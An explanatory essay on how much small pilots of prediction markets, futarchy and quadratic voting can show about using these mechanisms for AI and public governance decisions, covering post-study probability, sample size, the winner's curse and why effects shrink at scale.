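# What small-scale pilots can and cannot show about AI governance mechanisms

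## The mechanisms and what a pilot is

Prediction markets, futarchy and quadratic voting are what economists call mechanisms: sets of rules that turn many people's bets or votes into a forecast or a decision. All three began as proposals for companies and governments. Researchers have since proposed them for decisions about artificial intelligence, such as how a chatbot should treat political subjects or which safety research deserves support. Small communities have tried each of them. When a mechanism has worked among a few hundred people, an AI company or a ministry that reads about the trial has to decide whether to use it too.

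A claim that a pilot "worked" can mean that people turned up, the software ran and a result came out. It can also mean that the result was better than a committee would have produced, which takes far more evidence to establish.

### The three mechanisms

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on how an event turns out. Suppose the staff of an office trade a contract that pays $1 if their new building opens by September and nothing if it opens later. Someone who puts the chance at 80% will buy at 60 cents, which pushes the price up. Someone who knows the plumbing is behind schedule may sell. If the price settles at 70 cents, observers can read that as a 70% chance of opening by September. The chance of gain or loss encourages people to trade only when they know something relevant. Many such markets use play money (tokens without cash value, sometimes with prizes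 for the best traders), largely because gambling law makes cash markets difficult to set up.

Futarchy uses market forecasts to choose between options. For example, a town that wants more bus passengers might be able to afford only one of two new routes. It opens one market on next year's passenger numbers if it builds the northern route, and another on the numbers if it builds the southern one. On a fixed date, it builds the route with the higher forecast, cancels all trades in the other market and refunds the money. A year later, it counts the passengers and pays the traders who were right. These are called conditional markets because their trades count only if a stated condition is met.

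The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy as a form of national government in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007; first version 2000). Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, something like GDP with leisure, lifespan and the environment added, and would oversee its measurement afterwards. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise it, and a policy would become law if market prices showed that they clearly expected it to do so. Hanson's argument assumes that democracies fail largely because they do not pool the available information, that speculative markets are the best general institution for pooling it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well. The last assumption is harder to apply to smaller bodies, which have no GDP and must invent a measure of success. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*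 (2025), a study of voting and its alternatives in blockchain organisations, raises the related concern that a handful of people may settle the form of a futarchy decision and the values built into it, even where the members approve it in a routine vote.

Quadratic voting leaves the decision with voters but lets them show how much they care. Each voter gets a fixed budget of voice credits, which have no cash value, and spends them across several issues. The number of credits used on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast on it, so one vote takes one credit, two take four, and ten take a hundred. For example, the residents of a block of flats might each have a hundred credits to spend on four proposals, one of them for a lift. A top-floor resident with bad knees might put everything into the lift and get ten votes for it. A neighbour with mild views on all four could spend twenty-five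 credits on each and get five votes on each, twenty in all. Concentrating credits on one issue yields fewer votes overall because each additional vote on it takes more credits, from one for the first to nineteen for the tenth.

Lalley and Weyl argue in *Quadratic voting* that squaring is the only pricing rule under which the cost of one more vote rises in proportion to the votes already bought, so that a person who cares twice as much about an issue buys about twice as many votes. The total then reflects how strongly people on each side feel as well as how many of them there are. Their result assumes that people value votes in proportion to what they would gain from changing the outcome, and a trial can examine whether voters do think this way.

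### Who has proposed them, and for which decisions

The proposals for government in general are fairly old. In 2008, 22 economists, including several Nobel laureates, published a two-page appeal in *Science* for regulators to free prediction markets from needless restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) worked through three uses: advice on face masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a school board's choice among literacy programmes, and a central bank's interest rate. Posner and Weyl's *Voting Squared* recommends quadratic voting as a remedy for the tyranny of the majority, in which many people with a slight preference override a few with a great deal at stake. *Quadratic Voting as Efficient Corporate Governance* makes a similar case for companies, where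 majority shareholders can vote to move value away from minority shareholders.

The most developed forecasting proposal for AI concerns jobs. The essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI companies, big technology firms and philanthropic donors pay for markets that forecast employment and wages by occupation one, two and five years ahead. The prices are meant for governments planning retraining, among others. Retraining a displaced bookkeeper takes years, and the money is wasted if the new occupation disappears too. Sponsors would pay traders to keep the markets active, while the traders would risk their own capital on the forecasts. According to the essay, the amount of sponsorship needed is an open question.

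Public exchanges already run dozens of markets on AI, with about $25 million in trades. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) argues that they are not good enough to help anyone choose a model supplier or a regulation, partly because many are about which company will have the top-rated model within the week. Its author runs a company that sells AI forecasting, which competes with prediction markets, but the complaint about the markets' questions is easy to check and seems right.

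A second group of proposals concerns how to choose safety research. *AI Safety Research Futarchy*, a 2025 announcement by the research start-up Geodesic, invited the public to bet on which student projects the company should mentor. This was a smaller version of the conditional markets that the blockchain network Optimism used to choose grants. Donors can also use forecasts without a market. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* compares 18 public AI safety funding proposals by forecasting whether each would lead a specified actor to take a specified action, such as a sitting parliamentarian signing a campaign statement.

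Several large AI companies have asked members of the public for rules or principles for how their models should behave. According to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), much of this work was prompted by an OpenAI funding call, to which ten teams responded with interim reports. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls for extending public input to the infrastructure, objectives and training data of AI systems. Most company exercises have relied on discussion among a sample of the public. Quadratic voting is rare in this area, but Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) tried it with 114 people in the United States in *Aligning AI with Public Values*. Democratic legislators in Colorado had earlier used it to rank spending bills.

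The most ambitious scheme would govern AI agents after release. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a recurring decision in which verified people spend a special currency either to keep an agent running or to halt it. The scheme adds up contributions by quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting that favours many small contributors over one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters who give 4 units each outweigh a single objector who gives 36. If net support clears a set margin, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, and the licence must be renewed when it expires. Outside safety evaluators set a ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

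Chandra and colleagues have written a mathematical model that nobody has yet run with real stakeholders. They exclude cases of catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which they consider a market inappropriate. That leaves agents with reversible effects and a definable community of users, a much narrower scope than "AI governance" suggests.

### Experiments, pilots and the last word

Researchers can test a mechanism in a laboratory experiment, where they set the participants' payoffs. A researcher studying quadratic voting might tell one volunteer that option A will earn her $6 and another that it will cost him $2. The researcher then knows which option is best for the group and can check how often the vote picks it. Hanson cites laboratory markets in which four people traded $4 over four minutes and still pooled what they knew quite well.

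A pilot is a small, time-limited trial in which a real community addresses its own questions. Participants care about the answers for their own reasons, so a pilot can show how people act when the decision is theirs. But the organisers have no record of what each participant truly wants or knows, and there is usually no correct answer to compare with the result. For example, if a panel votes that a chatbot should describe a political debate in neutral language, the organisers can't look up whether that was the best choice.

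A mechanism's use is binding when its result takes effect automatically, and advisory when someone may overrule it. The Tony Blair Institute gives an advisory example about masks, in which health officials would look at the price and then decide for themselves. In its school example, which is binding, the board would commit beforehand to spending $10 million on whichever of three programmes had the highest price. The board could still reserve the right to cancel all the markets and start again if every programme looked unlikely to succeed.

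*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for how much power the public has over decisions about AI. At the lower levels, a public process informs a company, which interprets the advice as it likes. Above that, the process produces a finished decision that the company carries out unless it uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto it. At higher levels, the company gives up the veto. The paper places Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans wrote and rated principles for a model, among the processes that inform. Anthropic trained a research model on the principles and used one of them in a model it released.

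Advisory and binding mechanisms create different incentives, even though they can look similar when a company follows the advice nearly every time. If an official can discard the result, a lobby gains little by buying votes or manipulating a price, and an honest participant may not bother to study the question. Both would have more reason to make an effort if the result took effect automatically. An advisory pilot that ran without manipulation is therefore weak evidence about how a binding version would fare.

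### Four claims a pilot might support

Hanson expected the evidence to build up in stages. Designers would start with simulations, move to tests like those in an aircraft maker's wind tunnel, and then run field tests. After smaller experiments had succeeded, companies might use markets for large decisions, then a government agency might do the same, and later a nation. His own paper aimed only to make the idea plausible enough to justify the next prototype. He wrote that an engineer will happily work on a concept with a five per cent chance of success if success would pay thirty times the cost of trying.

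That is a sensible reason to run a pilot. It is no reason to adopt what the pilot tried, since on those odds the concept fails nineteen times in twenty. Between one stage and the next somebody has to say what the last trial established, and there are four claims it might support, each harder to support than the one before:

1. An organisation can run the mechanism.
2. Participants behave as the theory says they will.
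3. The mechanism does better than a named alternative.
4. It would still do better at full scale.

One completed trial can provide strong evidence that an organisation can run the mechanism. People have to understand the rules and take part, and the organisers have to produce a result on time. With markets, someone must also be able to settle the bets. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives the example of a contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double. Nobody could settle it, because nobody can observe what caused a change in sales. A contract on a published employment figure would avoid this problem. Pilots are an inexpensive way to find such faults.

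It is harder to establish whether people behave as the theories predict. In a prediction market, informed people should move the price, while uninformed people should stay away or lose money. Under quadratic voting, people should buy more votes the more the outcome matters to them. Organisers of a pilot can record every trade and vote, but they rarely know what the traders knew or how strongly the voters felt. Laboratory researchers do know, because they set the payoffs, so much of the evidence on behaviour has to come from people playing for small sums over questions they did not choose.

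To evaluate a mechanism by comparison, somebody has to name the alternative. Hanson regards the key policy question about any institution as how well it performs against the alternatives in the same situation, regardless of its absolute accuracy. He cites markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. This is the right kind of comparison, though eight forecasts is a small sample. A market on AI and jobs might be compared with a survey of economists, and quadratic voting on a chatbot's conduct with an ordinary vote or a day's discussion.

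Decisions are harder to compare than forecasts. A school board that pays for tutoring never finds out what would have happened if it had paid pupils for good marks instead. It can learn whether scores rose and whether the market's forecast was accurate, but not whether it chose the better programme.

A mechanism could beat its rival even though the participants did not behave as the theory predicts. For example, the pilot may have drawn unusually conscientious people, or the rival committee may have performed unusually badly that year. An organisation could reasonably continue with the mechanism after such a result, but it would have lost its best argument for expecting the same result elsewhere, because the theory is the basis for generalising from a few hundred volunteers to a much larger group of strangers.

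At full scale there are more participants, and usually more money and more people who want a particular answer. In the Tony Blair Institute's school example, a trader who has bet against an improvement in test scores could bribe a teacher to teach badly. Hardly anyone would try this in a pilot with only pocket money at stake. On the other hand, Asterisk holds that markets grow more accurate with more bettors, and it describes the internal markets that Google, Microsoft, the CIA and others have tried as uniformly small. A small pilot may therefore make a market look better or worse than it would be at full scale, and its results alone will not show which.

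## What a small number of trials can establish

A mechanism's effect often changes with scale, for reasons discussed later. But even if it improved decisions in a ministry as much as in a club of three hundred, a handful of trials would still leave a lot of uncertainty about its effect, because any single decision can turn out well or badly by luck. A short calculation shows how much uncertainty remains.

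### How likely a positive result is to be true

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if one at least as large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when the mechanism makes no difference. Someone deciding whether to adopt the mechanism needs to know the chance that it makes a difference, given the positive result, which economists call the post-study probability. Many people confuse the two and think a significant result has a 95% chance of being real. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, a paper about experiments on websites, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) found versions of this mistake in textbooks and in the documentation of companies that sell testing software.

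The chance that a positive result is true depends on three quantities. The prior is the share of ideas of the kind being tested that work. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. The false-positive rate is the chance that a study will find an effect when none exists, and is usually set at 0.05.

Imagine that researchers test 1,000 new mechanisms, of which 100 are truly better than a committee. The prior is then 0.1. With a power of 0.8, the researchers detect 80 of the 100. Of the 900 that are no better, 5%, or 45, look better by luck. The researchers therefore announce 125 successes, and 80 of these, or 64%, are real. In general:

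post-study probability = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

If the power is only 0.2, the researchers detect 20 of the good mechanisms and still get 45 false positives, so the post-study probability falls to 0.31. Such low power is common; Kohavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the median neuroscience study has a power of 21%.

Repeating a successful study can make its result much more credible. If the researchers rerun all 125 successful trials with a power of 0.8, about 64 of the 80 real successes will succeed again, but only about two of the 45 false ones will. The post-study probability rises to 0.97. With a power of 0.2, it takes four successes in a row to reach 0.97.

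The figure of 0.97 assumes that everyone hears about the second trial whether or not it succeeds. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) calculated the effect of having ten teams test the same idea independently. With the same prior and power, two successes among the ten teams give a post-study probability of only 0.56, and three give 0.91. A community that tries a mechanism and drops it may never write up the trial, so someone who reads about two successful pilots can't easily tell whether there were two attempts or ten. Flexible analysis also lowers the probability. If organisers find a way to present a quarter of their negative results as positive, a single success gives 0.25 instead of 0.64.

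A failed replication is also weak evidence if the study had little statistical power. Maniadis and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which mentioning an arbitrary number beforehand changed how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. With 116 students, they found an effect about half as large, which was not statistically significant. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that this result was entirely consistent with the original. Maniadis and colleagues had stressed that theirs was one small experiment. Similarly, if a second community tries quadratic voting and gets a disappointing result, that is weak evidence against it, just as the first community's success was weak evidence for it.

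The prior is the weakest part of the calculation. Kataria (2014), in a comment on the paper, criticised its assumption that the prior is known and argued that a poor guess can lead to worse conclusions than an ordinary significance test. Maniadis and colleagues replied that they had meant their tables to illustrate how inconclusive a surprising first finding can be. Companies that run thousands of website experiments can estimate the prior from their own records. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer list success rates for ideas that professionals had thought worth testing, from 8% for Airbnb's search team to 33% at Microsoft.

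Governance mechanisms have no comparable record, so it is better to use a range of priors. One significant result from a trial with a power of 0.8 raises the probability that the mechanism works to 0.46 if the prior is 0.05, and to 0.90 if the prior is 0.35. A sceptic and an enthusiast with these priors can therefore both interpret the same trial correctly and still disagree about whether the mechanism works.

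### How sure to be before acting

In *The Science of Using Science*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) propose that governments wait for a post-study probability of at least 0.95 before enacting a policy. They acknowledge that the figure is ad hoc. It is meant partly to create demand for replications, which would encourage researchers to produce results that hold up.

Whether 0.95 is a sensible threshold depends on the possible loss and gain. If G is the gain from adopting a mechanism that works and L is the loss from adopting one that doesn't, adoption is worthwhile on average when the probability that the mechanism works is higher than L / (L + G). A threshold of 0.95 therefore suits a decision in which the possible loss is 19 times the possible gain. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and one significant result from a well-powered study is enough, since it raises the probability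 from a prior of 0.1 to 0.64. A research group that wants to rank next month's projects by quadratic voting risks wasting an afternoon, so it has no good reason to wait for replications.

The blog post *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014) applies this reasoning to websites. A useless change to a sign-up button does very little harm compared with a useless drug that has bad side effects. Kohavi and Chen, who have studied how to reduce false positives in such tests, argue that false positives are expensive in many software domains.

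Being able to reverse a decision limits the harm from a mistake only if someone would notice the mistake. A website's owner can see sign-ups fall, but an AI company that lets a panel write its chatbot's rules may have no such measure. By the time anyone suspects that the choice was bad, some people may already be defending the rules. The threshold of 0.95 is far too strict for the research group, but the AI company should want one much closer to 0.95 than to 0.5.

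### How many decisions a comparison needs

High power takes many observations. To compare quadratic voting with a committee, an organisation might use each for a number of decisions and then score all the outcomes on the same scale. The scores will vary within each group, and the standard deviation measures how much. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer derive the number of observations needed on each side, for 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%:

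n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the smallest difference the organisation wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the organisation needs 63 decisions on each side, or 126 in all.

Half a standard deviation is a big improvement. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average decision under the better mechanism would score higher than about 69% of decisions under the other. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many decisions, about 250 on each side, because the formula squares the difference. A comparison at Optimism had three decisions on each side, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference of well over two standard deviations.

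An organisation needs fewer trials if both mechanisms answer the same questions, as they did in the Hewlett-Packard comparison, because a hard question is then hard for both. Even so, if the two mechanisms were equally likely to win each trial, a given one would win at least six out of eight about one time in seven.

Small comparisons also exaggerate effects, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance in them, whatever the true effect. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) revisit a study of 919 website visits, which had found that rounding the corners of buttons raised the share of visitors who clicked by 55%. They repeated the test on three websites with roughly two million users or more each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. They calculate that if rounding truly raised clicks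 by 2%, the original study had a power of 3%, and a significant result from it would overstate the effect by a factor of about 28.

### What counts as one observation

If 400 voters in a pilot decide together which project to fund, they make one decision with one outcome, so the pilot counts as only one trial towards the threshold of 63. Adding another 400 voters would make the vote less sensitive to who happened to turn up, but there would still be only one project and one outcome to assess.

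Participants count separately when the claim is about individuals. If people fill in their ballots privately, 400 ballots are good evidence of whether voters understand the credits, or whether they spend more on issues they have called important. Traders are harder to count because they all see the same price and react to one another. If hundreds of them follow one confident early buyer, the final price may contain little more information than that buyer had. Kohavi and colleagues point out a similar problem in the study of rounded buttons, which assigned each user to one design but counted visits, even though several visits by the same person are not independent.

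When a community makes ten decisions with a mechanism, they usually provide more than one but fewer than ten independent observations, because the same people take part, the same organisers explain the rules, and one piece of bad news can spoil several outcomes. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of decisions, m, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two decisions. Ten decisions count as about 2.7 independent ones if the correlation is 0.3, and as one if it is 1.

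### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Organisers may also want to know how often people will try to manipulate a mechanism. A pilot without manipulation can give them an upper bound. Suppose that each trial has the same chance, p, of manipulation, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no manipulation in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), known as the 95% upper bound.

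After one trial with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%. After ten such trials it is about 26%, and after a hundred about 3%. For more than about thirty trials, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to caution surgeons. Several teams had published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

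*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who try to be conservative by using the upper bound in later decisions may choose badly. After ten clean trials, the true rate of manipulation is probably far below the upper bound of 26%. Someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely would now expect about 8%, and another standard "neutral" starting point gives about 4.5%. It is better to start from what is known about the case, such as who would gain from manipulation and what they would have to spend or risk.

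The bound is most useful when a single failure would be serious. A manipulation rate of just 3% per decision gives a 78% chance of at least one manipulated result over fifty decisions. All these figures are valid only if the organisers would have noticed any manipulation in the trials they counted as clean.

### Choosing the best of several pilots

An organisation that has tried several mechanisms will probably adopt the one that did best. Suppose it tries ten that are equally good. Luck will raise some scores and lower others, so the top score will almost certainly be too high, by about 1.5 standard errors on average. This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

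A standard error is the typical amount by which luck moves an average score, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of decisions. If the organisation tries each mechanism on three decisions, the top-scoring mechanism will look about 0.9 standard deviations better than it is. Reliably detecting a real improvement just over half that size takes 126 decisions. With 63 decisions per mechanism, the exaggeration shrinks to about 0.2 standard deviations.

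*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes choosing a winner from predicting how well it will perform. If ten mechanisms are equally good, choosing the one that scored highest by luck does harm only if the organisation pays to switch or budgets for an improvement that won't appear. In the paper's simulations, taking the option with the highest score was generally the best way to choose. When the options were similar, the best predictions of the winner's performance came from cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another part to measure it.

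Correcting for having picked the best result makes the estimate less precise, and a small pilot has little data to split. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes a method that adjusts the margin of error to the amount of selection. An organisation with the resources can take the simpler route of testing the winning option again and counting only the new results.

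The winner's curse can also arise without a formal contest. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues show that the exaggeration of effects grows with the number of scientists working on related programmes, because governments and journals favour the largest measured effect. When an official reads about one pilot with remarkable results, it may be the one out of twenty that benefited most from chance.

### What one trial can prove

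One trial can prove that something is possible, or refute a claim that something always or never happens. If three hundred members of the public complete a quadratic ballot, that refutes the claim that the method is too complicated for ordinary people ever to use. The four-person laboratory markets that Hanson cites refute the claim that a market always needs a crowd. But one trial can't prove or refute a claim that a mechanism usually works, or works better than a committee, because those claims are about averages.

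Organisers may learn more by inviting people to attack a mechanism than by running a trial without inviting attacks. A single successful attack proves that manipulation is possible, but if nobody manipulates the mechanism in a single trial, manipulation could still occur in up to 95% of future trials.

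## Why effects change between a pilot and full use

Even if repeated trials leave no doubt that a mechanism works among three hundred people, it may work better or worse among three million. A scale-up effect is a change in a programme's benefits or costs when it moves from a trial to full use. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from schools, health care and energy saving, where researchers have run far more trials than on voting rules.

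Between 50% and 90% of programmes lose some of their effect at larger scale, according to *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy ‘voltage drops’*, a summary of research at the Australian National University. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast. It also includes programmes whose original result was a false positive, so they had no real effect to lose.

### How a real effect can shrink, vanish or grow

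Suppose a town gives a hundred children free tutoring, which raises their test scores by 10 points. The town then decides to tutor every child.

The hundred children may have been unusually likely to benefit, because parents who expect tutoring to help have the most reason to volunteer. If a quarter of the town's children would gain 10 points and the rest would gain 4, the average gain across the town would be 5.5. *What Can We Learn From Experiments?*, by Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, describes the same problem with Head Start, an American preschool programme. It adds that researchers have an incentive to pick participants who will respond strongly, and may do so without realising it.

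Sites can be as unrepresentative as people. A school that agrees to host a trial probably has a spare classroom and a head teacher who likes new ideas. Schools that join later because the town tells them to may have neither.

Different staff also run the programme in full use. Researchers often run their own trials and have good reason to follow the plan exactly. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues mention a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy that relied on small community organisations. The organisations struggled to find classrooms and hire health educators, and could not complete all eight sessions. If the town's new tutors deliver two-thirds of the planned sessions, and the benefit falls in proportion, the average gain drops from 5.5 points to about 3.7.

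Costs often rise at the same time. A small trial can use the office printer and keen graduate students who want a good reference. A town that needs five hundred tutors has to pay more to attract good ones or accept worse ones. If the cost per child rises from $200 to $300, each point of improvement costs about $80, compared with $20 in the trial.

A spillover is an effect on people who don't take part in a program. Suppose test scores decide who gets the fifty places at a selective school. In a trial of tutoring, tutored children win places that other children would have had. When every child has a tutor, there are still only fifty places, so this benefit disappears even if all the children learn more. Other spillovers are helpful. For example, a vaccinated child is less likely to infect her classmates.

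People outside a programme may also respond to it once it is large enough to affect them. A tutoring pilot with a hundred children is too small to prompt this, but a much larger programme might lead schools to close their own homework clubs or teachers to campaign against low-paid tutors.

Some changes help the programme. A $100,000 booking system adds $1,000 per child to the cost of a trial with a hundred children, but only $10 per child to the cost of a programme for ten thousand. A large programme can also afford to compare several versions and keep the best.

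### Published effects that were too large to begin with

Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that don't much change people's options or financial incentives. After academics reported large effects, governments set up "nudge units" to use the technique. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials with every comparable trial run by two of the largest American units, including the failures.

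The 26 academic trials covered about 505,000 people, and the average nudge raised the share who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. The government units ran 126 trials on 23 million people, with an average increase of 1.4 points. The effect appeared to be about five-sixths smaller at scale.

Most of the gap seems to come from selective publication. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial if it lacked a significant result. The typical academic nudge reached only 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than 6.3 points, so the published trials tended to be those with very large estimates. Correcting for this, they estimate that the academic nudges had a true average effect of 3.9 points. On that estimate, 4.8 of the 7.3 points of difference, or about two-thirds, were an artifact of selective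 publication.

The remaining 2.5 points appear to be a real difference, mostly because the nudges differed. Academics more often used face-to-face contact or redesigned the choice, while government units were usually limited to letters and emails. Academic involvement made no clear difference in itself.

This division is rough because the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.9 points. The true academic average could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to over 7 points. But in their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos also found that academic trials with high statistical power had effects of around 1 point. That is close to the government figure, which supports the view that selection explains most of the gap.

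Someone who had read only the journals would have got the direction of the effect right but its size badly wrong. Even the small effect may be worthwhile, because rewording a letter that a government already sends costs almost nothing. When the researchers asked for forecasts of the government results, the median academic predicted 4 points and the median practitioner 1.95. People who have run a mechanism repeatedly, and seen its weak results as well as its strong ones, may predict its effect better than people who have read about it.

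### The first sites are rarely typical

Opower, an American company, mails households a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours', along with energy-saving tips. The letters were much the same everywhere. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers all 111 of the company's randomised trials, involving 8.6 million households, so publication bias can't explain its findings.

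In the first ten trials, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. These trials included 508,000 households, so chance could hardly have distorted the average, yet the next 101 trials averaged only 1.26%. Allcott tried to predict the later results by adjusting for differences between households, such as home size, but his predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or about a third to a half of the actual reduction. Adjusting for electric heating made the predictions worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had more of these homes, so the method predicted larger savings when they were in fact smaller.

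Part of the decline came from utilities sensibly starting with customers who used a lot of electricity, and so had more to save, before expanding to others. Places with many environmentalists also adopted the programme sooner, and their residents responded more to the letters. Profit-making utilities tended to join later and get weaker results, perhaps because their customers trusted them less.

An even earlier experiment, which delivered comparisons by hand to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had effects three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten trials. Pilots of voting rules and markets are at a similarly early stage, and the communities that volunteer for them probably include many people who find the mechanism interesting. We would learn little from ten successful pilots in such communities about how the mechanism would work in a ministry whose staff have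 to use it.

### The same contract under two employers

Both of these studies compared trials that differed in several ways at once. Researchers in Kenya randomly assigned who ran a programme. Schools there were short of teachers, and earlier trials elsewhere had shown that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts that the school could decline to renew. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, divided 192 state schools into three equal groups. One group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, another got one on identical terms through the government, and the third got none.

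After 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools had risen by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the schools without a contract teacher. In the government's schools they had risen by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures adjust for the schools' scores before the trial. Without that adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for earlier scores is normal practice, and Bold and colleagues found that the result held up in other checks. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level when they compare each school with its own past results. This evidence is too weak to prove that governments spoil what charities do well, although many people cite the study as proof.

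Its account of why the government's version might have failed is at least as useful as its numbers. Four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country at about half of a permanent teacher's pay. The national teachers' union had already opposed the plan and demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. A teacher who expects a permanent job soon has less incentive to earn a contract renewal. Surveys of the teachers suggest that the dispute weakened this incentive in the government's schools but not in the charity's. The government also paid salaries later and made fewer monitoring visits than the charity did.

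A trial in 64 schools would hardly have worried the union if no national programme had been planned. Similarly, committee members may tolerate a pilot of a mechanism that takes decisions away from them, then fight the permanent version.

Some programmes still work when a government runs them. Bold and colleagues point to large deworming campaigns, which grew out of an earlier trial. Who hands out a deworming pill probably matters less than who enforces a teacher's contract.

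Details of design can matter as much as who takes part. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) reviews recent work on why experiments on the same question give different answers. Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people to different designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the typical sampling error. Holzmeister and colleagues drew on 86 studies of this kind and found that choices about design and analysis changed results more than differences between populations did. Allowing for those choices roughly doubled the margin of error. Recruiting more people for a single pilot does not reduce this extra uncertainty, so organisers would have to try several versions of the instructions or the ballot.

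### Why a mechanism may have no effect per person

Allcott's predictions were too high, but the quantity he was predicting was well defined. In his model, a household uses Y(1) units of electricity if it gets the letters and Y(0) if it doesn't, and the difference is the effect on that household. The programme's effect is the average of these differences. If the company mails twice as many similar households, it can expect to save about twice as much electricity.

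A vote or a market price doesn't divide up this way, because it is a single result that depends on what everyone does. Suppose 300 people use quadratic voting on four proposals, one of them for a park. Each has 100 credits and spends 25 on each proposal, which buys five votes. With 160 people in favour of the park and 140 against, it wins by 800 votes to 700. Now suppose 21 of the opponents agree to spend all their credits on the park, which gets them ten votes each. The total against rises to 805 and the park loses, even though the other 279 people voted exactly as before.

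If the park's supporters expect this, some of them will concentrate their credits too, and the park may still win. The best way for each person to vote depends on how the others are likely to vote, and that may change as the group grows or the stakes rise. So nobody can work out what quadratic voting does for a typical voter and then multiply by the number of voters. People's effects on one another produce the result of a vote or a market, whereas spillovers and other people's responses were side effects in the tutoring example.

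The change can also be sudden. Organising 21 voters takes time and perhaps money. Nobody would do it to stop a park bench, but a company might do it to win a $10 million contract. A community could run dozens of small votes without a gradual decline in the results or any other sign of trouble, and then have its first large vote captured.

More participants can also make a mechanism more accurate, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. If each person's estimate has a typical error of 1 and the errors are independent, going from 100 people to 10,000 reduces the typical error of the group's average from 0.1 to 0.01. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because everyone reads the same news, either group is only about as accurate as three independent people, and the error stays at about 0.55. Recruiting people with different sources of information would then reduce the error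 far more than recruiting a larger group.

A pilot can show people's habits, but using those habits to predict the result at full scale requires a theory of how people will respond to new incentives and to each other. Economists have argued for decades about how far small experiments can support such theories.

### Whether laboratory results carry over

Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel prize for establishing laboratory experiments in economics, set out the optimistic view in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). His principle of parallelism holds that what researchers learn about markets and other mechanisms in the laboratory also applies outside it, wherever the other relevant conditions are similar. He compared this to astronomers' assumption that the laws of physics are the same everywhere.

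Smith had two replies to people who called experiments unrealistic. If an experiment leaves out a feature that the theory under test also leaves out, the complaint is as much about the theory as about the experiment. If the critic has no evidence from outside the laboratory that the feature matters, the complaint is speculation. Still, he didn't think parallelism was guaranteed, and he wanted field tests of every firm laboratory result.

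On this view, a pilot is one of those field tests, and a vague complaint that it was "only a pilot" deserves little weight, though a more specific complaint may deserve a lot. For example, the theory of prediction markets relies on traders having something to gain or lose, so someone who objects that a pilot used play money is objecting that it left out part of the theory.

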